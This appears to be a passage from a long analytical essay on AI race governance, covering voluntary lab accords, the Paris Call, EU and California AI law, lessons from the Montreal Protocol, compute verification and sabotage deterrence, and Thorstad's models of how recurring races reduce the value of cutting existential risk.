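The accord does best on verification, because it brings in outside auditors. But the companies don't have to publish what the auditors find, so their rivals may learn little. The accord has no penalty and no provision for entrants. It leaves each lab free to develop as fast as it likes, which is why *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* concludes that it will not slow the race. Turning the four layers into law would not change that. But Gan's model doesn't measure how well the audits work, and auditors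 who already knew the labs could be useful later if governments agreed on a limit on development speed and needed it checked.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including France, Canada, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but left out Japan's Sakana AI, for a total of nine governments and nine companies. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

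The Paris Call goes further than the accord in some ways. It remains open to new signatories, and its signatories want evaluation tools that keep pace with new models. Developers promise to build ways of shutting their models down, including during training and internal use, which are stages that a rule about release dates would not cover. But they promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and they accept no common limit on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks means of enforcement. A developer that broke its promises would suffer only some damage to its reputation.

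### Binding law as a common floor

Law can supply the missing penalty. The EU's AI Act covers any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, so it binds new developers as soon as they start selling there. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations normally counts as posing a systemic risk, so its developer has to evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can revise the threshold. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

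On paper, the Act meets all four requirements better than either voluntary agreement. But a fine deters a company only if the expected fine exceeds what the company gains from the breach. A company with a turnover of $50 billion risks a fine of at most $1.5 billion. If it thinks it has an even chance of escaping the fine, any breach worth more than $750 million is still profitable. The Act also sets no limit on speed, and a developer can largely avoid it by using a model only for its own research outside the EU.

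California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, puts its main duties on developers with revenues above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents to the state. They may change the framework if they publish and explain the change. The state can therefore punish a company for breaking a current promise, but not for weakening the promise first, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

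The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Under the revenue test, a well-funded newcomer also has lighter duties until its sales grow, even if its model is as dangerous as the leading companies' models.

Both laws still set a minimum standard, because they reduce what a company could gain by being the only one to skip an evaluation or hide an incident. Companies can keep competing on everything beyond that minimum, including how fast they build the next model.

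### Why the Montreal Protocol lasted

The best precedent for a lasting agreement is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, in which governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and the phase-out has largely succeeded.

The Montreal Protocol gave countries reasons to join. Members restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members and gave poorer countries extra time and money to comply. Members could also tighten the limits on listed chemicals without ratifying a new treaty. When manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, members agreed in 2016 to phase those down too. Navies had also moved to substitutes after the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, but this time members extended the agreement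 to cover the substitute.

Scientists can check compliance by sampling the air. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. A few years of cheating did limited harm because the ozone layer takes decades to recover anyway, but taking six years to detect a violation would be far too slow for AI.

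The payoffs also favored cooperation much more. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, so complying cost them little, and a factory that cheated got cheaper foam but no lasting lead over other countries. In the terms of the game, the 8 for cheating was close to the 5 for cooperating. The economist Scott Barrett, cited in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), argues that environmental treaties work when their terms make it worthwhile for countries to join and comply. AI has no comparable substitute, because a safer but weaker model doesn't give its owner what a stronger one would. An AI treaty could copy the protocol's trade restrictions by denying advanced chips to countries that stay outside, but it would have to offer members much more in return for their restraint.

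### Whether China would slow down

Any rule that binds only American companies faces the objection that China would carry on. Gan models this with a leading country and a follower six months behind. In the model, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both race. If only the leader adopts a ceiling on monthly risk, the danger from its own labs falls, but the global risk rises to 97%. This happens because the ceiling slows the leader late in the takeoff period, which lets the follower catch up when AI models are most dangerous.

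If the leader instead pauses alone for 12 months and continues its safety research, the global risk falls to 29%, almost as low as the 27% when both countries pause. The follower needs the whole 12 months to make up its six-month lag, because it progresses mostly by learning from the leader and has less to learn as it gets closer. If the leader paused alone for longer, the follower would overtake it. A joint pause can last longer, and 24 months would lower the risk to 7%. All these figures assume that the first country to finish the takeoff period ends the danger from both. Without that assumption, even the 24-month joint pause leaves the risk at 79%.

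*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* questions whether China is racing. The secrecy and controls that marked the nuclear arms race are not yet visible, and China doesn't obviously talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

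This is good evidence against assuming that China is racing, but weaker evidence about what China would do if an American pause gave it a chance to take the lead. The United States could find out more by offering to pause if China did the same and accepted inspections. If China refused, the United States would lose little, since it would not have slowed down while waiting for an answer.

### Why a pause gets harder to keep

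Gan also considers a joint pause that either country might secretly break. In his example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time, but only 1.0 if inspectors catch it early enough for the other to start racing again. If they catch it with probability p, cheating has an expected payoff of 3.2 − 2.2p, which is no more than 2.5 when p is at least 32%. Inspectors therefore don't have to be very good to deter a rational cheat, although at that detection rate a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

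Inspection gets harder the longer the pause lasts, because both countries keep adding chips and a secret programme that starts later can move faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader if it cheated at the start, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year, and 5.7 months after two. Detecting a breach in half the time takes twice as much monitoring, and neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating.

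| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |

Gan chose these payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a pause from 2035 to 2040, which on these numbers would need much cheaper monitoring or a limit on new chips to last that long. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and the pause could not start at the example's monitoring cost. An agreement may therefore be easier to reach while one side has a clear lead.

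The threat to start racing again must be believable too. If a race is very likely to kill everyone, a country that catches its rival cheating may prefer to stay paused. When Gan uses the takeoff model's risk estimates, the threat becomes believable only after six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. Monitoring becomes too expensive about four months later.

### What inspectors can check in 2026

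In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide verification into keeping known chips within the rules, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They reviewed eight proposals and found that most of the attention has gone to known chips.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that inspectors could start visiting declared data centres now, but inspections need a lot of staff and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding kind of audit, which would detect active deception, is not yet feasible. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre's computers and the outside world to give inspectors raw evidence of what the computers did. These records would not reveal an undeclared data centre.

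New chips are easier to track than almost any other weapon-related technology because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, three companies supply their fast memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Governments could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored site, or stop production if that failed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using export controls to practise verification, for example with video inspections to confirm where chips have gone. This would let governments test the methods before a treaty depended on them.

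Hidden chips are the weak point in such agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but its catalogue of large data centres gives locations for only 15%. Satellites can reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Suppose a forbidden training run needs 100,000 such chips today and that number falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, the run would need about 3,700 chips, which could fit in a building that satellites might miss.

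Governments should therefore count existing chips early, while violating an agreement still requires a large site. If they then track every new chip, they have to find the old ones only once. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis excludes consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, which a treaty might eventually have to cover too.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Even without a treaty, states could punish a rival that seeks a monopoly on superintelligence by sabotaging its efforts. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect such sabotage against any state that tries. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it could deter states from trying.

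A threat of sabotage would apply even to countries that had signed nothing, and it wouldn't depend on future rounds. Suppose successful sabotage would leave a cheating country with 1 instead of 8. If the chance of successful sabotage is s, cheating is worth 8 − 7s on average, which is no more than 5 when s is at least 43%. But the rival has to notice the breach, be willing to attack and succeed. If each of these has a 75% chance, the overall chance is 42%, just too low to deter cheating.

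Critics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in their 2025 reply *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the chances are even that good. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* leaves open whether cyberattacks could do enough damage, and a strike on a nuclear power's data centres could start a war. Timing is also harder than in nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, because sabotage has to come before a breakthrough that is hidden from outsiders. A government would have to act on a guess and might attack a rival that was only running safety tests.

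The threat could also undermine verification by giving each country a reason to hide its data centres or put them underground. It would fit better with a treaty if inspections protected a country from attack by showing rivals that it wasn't secretly advancing. Rivals would have to trust the inspectors, though, and the arrangement would stop working once a dangerous project could fit in a building the inspectors didn't know about.

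## What recurrence does to the value of reducing existential risk

If AI races recur, surviving the current one only gives humanity time until the next. *High risk, low reward*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, gives a way to calculate how much this reduces the value of making the current race safer. Thorstad writes about existential risk in general and says little about AI, but his model can also describe AI races.

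Thorstad argues against the claim that the best ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomical value, far beyond that of fighting poverty or disease. Many people who make this claim also think the risk is high. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Thorstad argues that a higher risk often makes reducing it less important, although the opposite seems natural.

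### What one safer century is worth

Thorstad starts from a simple model devised by Ord. Each century that humanity survives is worth v, each carries the same risk r, and a catastrophe ends all value permanently. Call the expected value of the future W. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, and then has this century's v and a future that again has the value W. So

W = (1 − r)(v + W), which means W = v(1 − r)/r.

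At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only 4v. At 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival is worth v + W, which equals v/r, so the gain is

fr × v/r = fv.

The value of cutting the risk by a given proportion doesn't depend on r. When r is high, cutting it by a tenth lowers the chance of catastrophe by more percentage points, but the future this saves is worth less, because a later catastrophe will probably destroy it anyway. These effects cancel out, so halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth exactly as much as halving it from 2% to 1%. A cut of a fixed number of percentage points, however, is worth less when the risk is high. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.005v if the risk is 20%, and 0.5v if it is 0.2%.

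A gain of 0.1v is still large. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, values 2023 at 8 billion people living at about 85% of full health. A century is then worth 680 billion healthy years of life, and cutting the risk by a tenth is worth 68 billion. A programme that achieved this for a trillion dollars would cost about $15 per healthy year, which is extremely cheap. But cutting the risk by a trillionth would be worth only about eight months of one healthy life. The model therefore leaves a good case for large, affordable reductions in risk, but undermines the argument that even a minute reduction outweighs everything else.

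### How much depends on when the danger ends

Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis, usually credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan, is the most promising way to hold both that existential risk is high now and that reducing it has astronomical value. Sagan imagined that many civilisations discover technologies that can destroy them, and that some learn to limit their use and survive while others perish. In Thorstad's version, the risk is r in each of the next N centuries and then falls permanently to a much lower level, r₁. The safe future that follows is worth S = v(1 − r₁)/r₁.

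Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N − 1)S.

The first term is the gain during the dangerous centuries, which is at most fv. The second is the gain from reaching the safe future. The cut adds fr to the chance of surviving this century, but humanity still has to survive the other N − 1 dangerous ones.

Suppose the race happens only once, with an existential risk of 20% this century and 0.01% in every later century. The safe future is worth 9,999v, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1 × 0.2 × 9,999v, or about 200v. The table gives the value of the same cut in other cases.

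| Centuries with a 20% risk | Then 1% a century | Then 0.1% a century | Then 0.01% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2v | 20v | 200v |
| 2 | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 20 | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3v |
| All of them | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

If the race fully recurs, as in the bottom row, making this century safer is worth 1/2,000 as much as in a one-off race.

A few recurrences do much less damage. One more race with a 20% risk takes away only about a fifth of the value, and five races in a row leave 82v. But the risk also has to fall a long way afterwards for the cut to be worth much. Even a fall from 20% to 1% after a single dangerous century, which most people would call a great success, leaves the cut worth only 2v.

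Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. The first is in danger for only one weekend, so it makes sense for them to spend a lot on surviving it. The second is in danger for a year and will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they would do better to spend the money on enjoying the time left.

Whether pessimism raises or lowers the value of a cut in risk also depends on how long the danger lasts. Suppose the risk per century eventually falls to 0.01%. With one dangerous century, someone who raises their estimate of its risk from 2% to 20% should value the same proportional cut ten times as much, at 200v instead of 20v. With twenty dangerous centuries, raising the estimate for each from 2% to 20% lowers the value from about 14v to 3v. The second term is largest when r is 1/N.

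Races might also return after long quiet periods. *How bad would human extinction be?*, Rethink Priorities' summary of Muñoz Morán's report, introduces a "Great Filters Hypothesis", in which humanity faces one or more periods of unusually high risk with low risk in between. The time of perils is the special case with only one such period.

If dangerous races recur forever, cutting the risk of one race by a tenth is worth about a tenth of the value of the time until the next. If v is the value of a century, the reduction is worth 0.01v with a race every decade, 1v with one every thousand years, and almost 10v with one every ten thousand years. So if a new race begins with every few generations of AI models, and each is as dangerous as the last, the value of surviving one of them is very small.

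### Making this race safer or preventing the next

Most work on AI safety aims to make the current race less dangerous. Some could also make every later race less dangerous, and some could stop the race from recurring. If existential risk would otherwise be 20% in every century, these three effects differ enormously in value.

| What changes | Expected value of the future | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4v | None |
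| This century's risk falls to 18% | 4.1v | 0.1v |
| Every century's risk falls to 18% | 4.56v | 0.56v |
| Every century's risk falls to 2% | 49v | 45v |
| The risk falls to 1% after this century | 80v | 76v |
| The risk falls to 0.01% after this century | 8,000v | 7,996v |

A law that permanently made every race a tenth safer would add only about half a century's value. Ending recurrence after the first century would add about 14,000 times as much, even if the first century were no safer. A one-in-a-thousand chance of ending it then would add about eight centuries' value in expectation.

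These figures should not persuade anyone to accept a single winner regardless of the risk of tyranny, because the model treats every existential catastrophe as extinction, worth zero. If we counted permanent tyranny as zero too, ending the race would raise the value of the future from 4v to 80v even with a 99% chance of producing one. But a tyranny that lasts for a million years could be much worse than extinction. If it were as bad as a free future of the same length would be good, ending the race would be worthwhile only if the chance of tyranny were below about 50%.

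The value of a measure also depends on how long its effects last. In an example from Rethink Priorities, the universe lasts 10,000 years, and the risk is about 0.22% a year for the first century, or 20% in total, and 0.01% a year after that. Halving the risk for five years is worth only 28.6 times the value of the current year, because the higher risk returns for the remaining 95 years of the century.

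If the same 20% risk were concentrated in those five years, as it might be during a transition to advanced AI, halving it would be worth about 600 times the value of the current year. Pacing could therefore be very valuable in a one-off race even if its effects lasted only a few years. In a recurring race, developers would have to pace themselves each time.

### Whether a small chance of safety is enough

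Nobody has to be certain that the race is one-off. If there is a 1% chance that it is, and a 99% chance that it recurs forever, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth

0.01 × 200v + 0.99 × 0.1v, or about 2.1v.

That is about twenty times its value in a race that is certain to recur, and almost all of it comes from the 1% chance that the race happens only once. This chance counts for so much because a future in which races recur is usually short. If humanity survived for thirty centuries, someone who started with a 1% credence in the one-off race should by then have raised it to about 87%.

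The value could be higher still, because a risk of 0.01% a century is not especially low. A civilisation that faced it would probably end within about a million years. Carl Shulman expects the rate of catastrophe to approach zero. If the rate fell to one in a million per century, the cut in risk would be worth 20,000v in a one-off race, and a 1% chance of such a race would add 200v to the expected value.

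Thorstad accepts that a small chance can be enough, but he thinks the combined effect of several doubts could still put other causes ahead. Some estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are many orders of magnitude higher than those for other good causes. Doubts about the time of perils lower these estimates by several orders of magnitude, and other doubts, such as whether the future will be good, may lower them further.

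He also argues that even a 1% credence needs support. A quantity that rises steeply, then falls almost to nothing and stays there permanently is unusual in nature. He thinks most people would give such a pattern a probability below one in a million unless they had a specific argument for it. At one in a million, the chance of a one-off race adds only 0.0002v.

That seems too low as a starting point. Our species has survived for about 300,000 years, so a 20% risk in one century is already a sharp break with the past, and it would also be strange for the risk to then stay at 20% for thousands of years. There are specific arguments that advanced AI could make the world much safer, and specific objections to them, so near-certainty either way would be hard to justify. In this calculation, the one-off case matters as much as the recurring one once the probability that the race is one-off reaches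 about one in 2,000.

Thorstad's better answer is that the probability depends on the exact claim. It is easier to believe that risk will fall for a few centuries than that it will never rise again. If risk sometimes returns to its present level, the future is much shorter and the cut in risk is worth much less. Evidence that the current AI race will end is therefore not enough to support the 200v figure, which also requires that later technologies not start races that are just as dangerous.

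### Whether a century is the right unit

Some critics object to measuring risk by the century. They think much of the danger from AI comes from a single step, and we don't know when it will happen. Suppose the step carries a 20% risk and is equally likely to occur in any of the next ten centuries. Seen from today, the risk is 2% in each of those centuries. Someone who assumed that this 2% would continue forever would value the future at 49v, but the total risk from the step is only 20%, and the danger ends once humanity has taken it.

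This is a good objection to reading too much into a rate, since a fairly steady risk in the short term is compatible with a very long future. But it doesn't show that there is only one dangerous step, and it doesn't apply to danger that comes with each passing year, such as the continuing risk of nuclear war. For races, it means the question is how many dangerous steps remain, and whether they ever run out, rather than how many dangerous centuries remain.

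### If later centuries are worth more

A century with a larger, healthier population may be worth more than this one, so *High risk, low reward* also calculates what happens if the value of a century grows while the risk stays constant. The tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one under linear growth, a hundred times as much under quadratic growth, and a thousand times as much under cubic growth.

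| Growth in value | 10% cut in this century's risk, if risk is always 20% | The same cut, if risk is always 2% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v |

Growth makes a cut in existential risk more valuable in every case, but a high recurring risk removes most of that gain because humanity is unlikely to survive to the most valuable centuries.

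Cubic growth could happen if people settled space in every direction at a constant speed. Thorstad doubts that such settlement will begin soon enough, and notes that the best forecasts show population declining. He also rejects endless exponential growth, since income per person growing at 2.1% a year would exceed 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries.

People who expect advanced AI to transform the economy have a better reply, because they expect value to jump suddenly instead of growing steadily. Suppose every century after this one is worth a million times as much as this one. Even if the race recurs forever with a 20% risk each century, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is then worth about 80,000 times the value of this century. Muñoz Morán models a similar path, logistic growth, in which value rises steeply and then levels off.

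The jump has to come soon, because if it comes after fifty centuries, the cut is worth only about 1.5v. A millionfold increase in production also might not bring a millionfold increase in value, unless it supported vastly more people or digital minds with good lives. Still, someone who believes the race is permanent can avoid Thorstad's conclusion by expecting such a jump, without assuming that the danger ever falls.

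### Why Thorstad doubts that the danger will end

*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022), an earlier version of the argument, called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false". *High risk, low reward* is milder and finds the main arguments for the hypothesis inconclusive.

One argument that the dangerous period will end is that humanity will settle other planets, so that no single disaster can kill everyone. Settlements would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the existential risk from all natural causes at only one in ten thousand over the next century. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would be safe from a hostile superintelligence in control of Earth. Settlements around distant stars might be safer, but they would take many millennia to build, and the argument requires the dangerous period to be short.

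Another argument for the hypothesis is that humanity will become wiser and more united. Thorstad points out that two countries each contain more than 15% of the world's population. If such a country went from considering only its own people to considering everyone, the number of people it considered would grow by a factor of less than seven. Even for a country with 5% of the world's population, the factor would be only twenty. That would be a large improvement, but the hypothesis needs a far larger reduction in risk.

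Thorstad finds a third argument more impressive. It comes from an economic model of existential risk published in 2020 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later argued that the United States should use its lead in AI to make AI safe. In the model, as people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose in a catastrophe, so they spend a growing share of their resources on safety. Under some conditions, this spending drives the risk towards zero quickly enough to give humanity a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

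Thorstad's main objection is that risk comes from consumption in Aschenbrenner's model, whereas most people worried about AI or engineered diseases think it comes from new technology. He adds that the result holds only if society divides its resources in the best possible way. Safety protects everyone, so each country would prefer others to pay for it. Anyone who thinks AI is dangerous because of competition has particular reason to doubt that society will divide its resources this well, since developers in a multipolar trap can neglect safety however rich they are.

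That leaves AI as the most likely way for the time of perils to end. Thorstad mentions the idea that AI could put civilisation under a single entity able to manage existential risks, but leaves it for other work. David Bernard examines it in a report for Rethink Priorities, listing 18 premises that might be needed for the view that aligned AI will end the time of perils and make reducing existential risk overwhelmingly valuable. He thinks it is reasonable to give the whole view a low probability, and suggests that anyone who relies on it should be comfortable acting on chances below 1%.

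If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 75% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 0.56%. At 50% each, it would be 0.00038%. Bernard warns against relying on this calculation, and he doesn't claim that every premise is necessary. The premises also aren't independent, since an AI that could stop every later misaligned AI could probably prevent many other disasters too.

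Only five of the 18 are directly about the risk falling and staying low:

- aligned AI can deal with the other existential risks
- it can stop any misaligned AI that somebody builds later
- it stays aligned indefinitely
- no malicious person or group ever controls an AI that simply follows orders
- no unknown danger appears that it can't handle

If each premise is 75% likely, and still assuming independence, there is a 24% chance that all five are true, which would make cutting this century's risk by a tenth worth about 47v. If each is 50% likely, the chance is 3% and the cut is worth about 6v. The other premises mostly concern whether the risk is high now, whether the future would be good and how to value it, so they don't make the race more likely to recur. But the list doesn't include an end to competition, and Bernard notes that AI might make wars between great powers harder to prevent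 by speeding up arms races.

### When pessimism about competition fits with a short time of perils

Anyone who thinks AI is dangerous because developers compete has to explain why competition will soon stop being dangerous. Whether they can depends on why they think competition is dangerous.

| Why competition makes AI dangerous now | What would end the danger | Does this fit with a short time of perils? |
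|---|---|---|
| It makes developers rush through one dangerous step | Completing the step | Yes, even if they keep competing afterwards |
| Careful AI is more expensive than careless AI | Research that removes the difference in cost | Yes, if later technologies don't restore it |
| Several developers are close together | A winner that nobody can challenge | Yes, if the winner lasts and humanity survives the contest |
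| Developers cannot trust or check each other | Reliable inspection and penalties | Yes, if these keep up with new competitors and technologies |
| Competitors always give up any safety that costs them something | Nothing, as long as there are competitors and safety has a cost | No |

The top row is the easiest to defend because it doesn't require people or companies to behave differently. Developers could be just as competitive in a thousand years, but the first technology that could escape everyone's control would already have been built. Those who hold this view still have to explain why no later invention would be as dangerous.

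The view in the bottom row is common in arguments about AI races. It is inconsistent with placing an astronomical value on making this race safer, unless later centuries are worth vastly more than this one. If someone explains today's high risk by saying that no agreement can ever hold, because a competitor will always cheat, they can't then rely on agreements to keep the risk at 0.01% for the next million years. They could rely on a single winner instead, but then the value they place on reducing risk depends on whether such a winner emerges and what it does with its power.

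Most people will be unsure which row is right, and this affects what they should work on. Somebody who gives the one-off race a 10% chance and endless recurrence the other 90% should value a 10% cut in this century's risk at about 20v, and raising the chance that the race is one-off from 10% to 11% at about 80v. The two are worth the same if the one-off race has a 40% chance, and above that the cut is worth more. These figures leave out difficulty, and reducing the danger of the current race may well be easier than preventing all the later ones.
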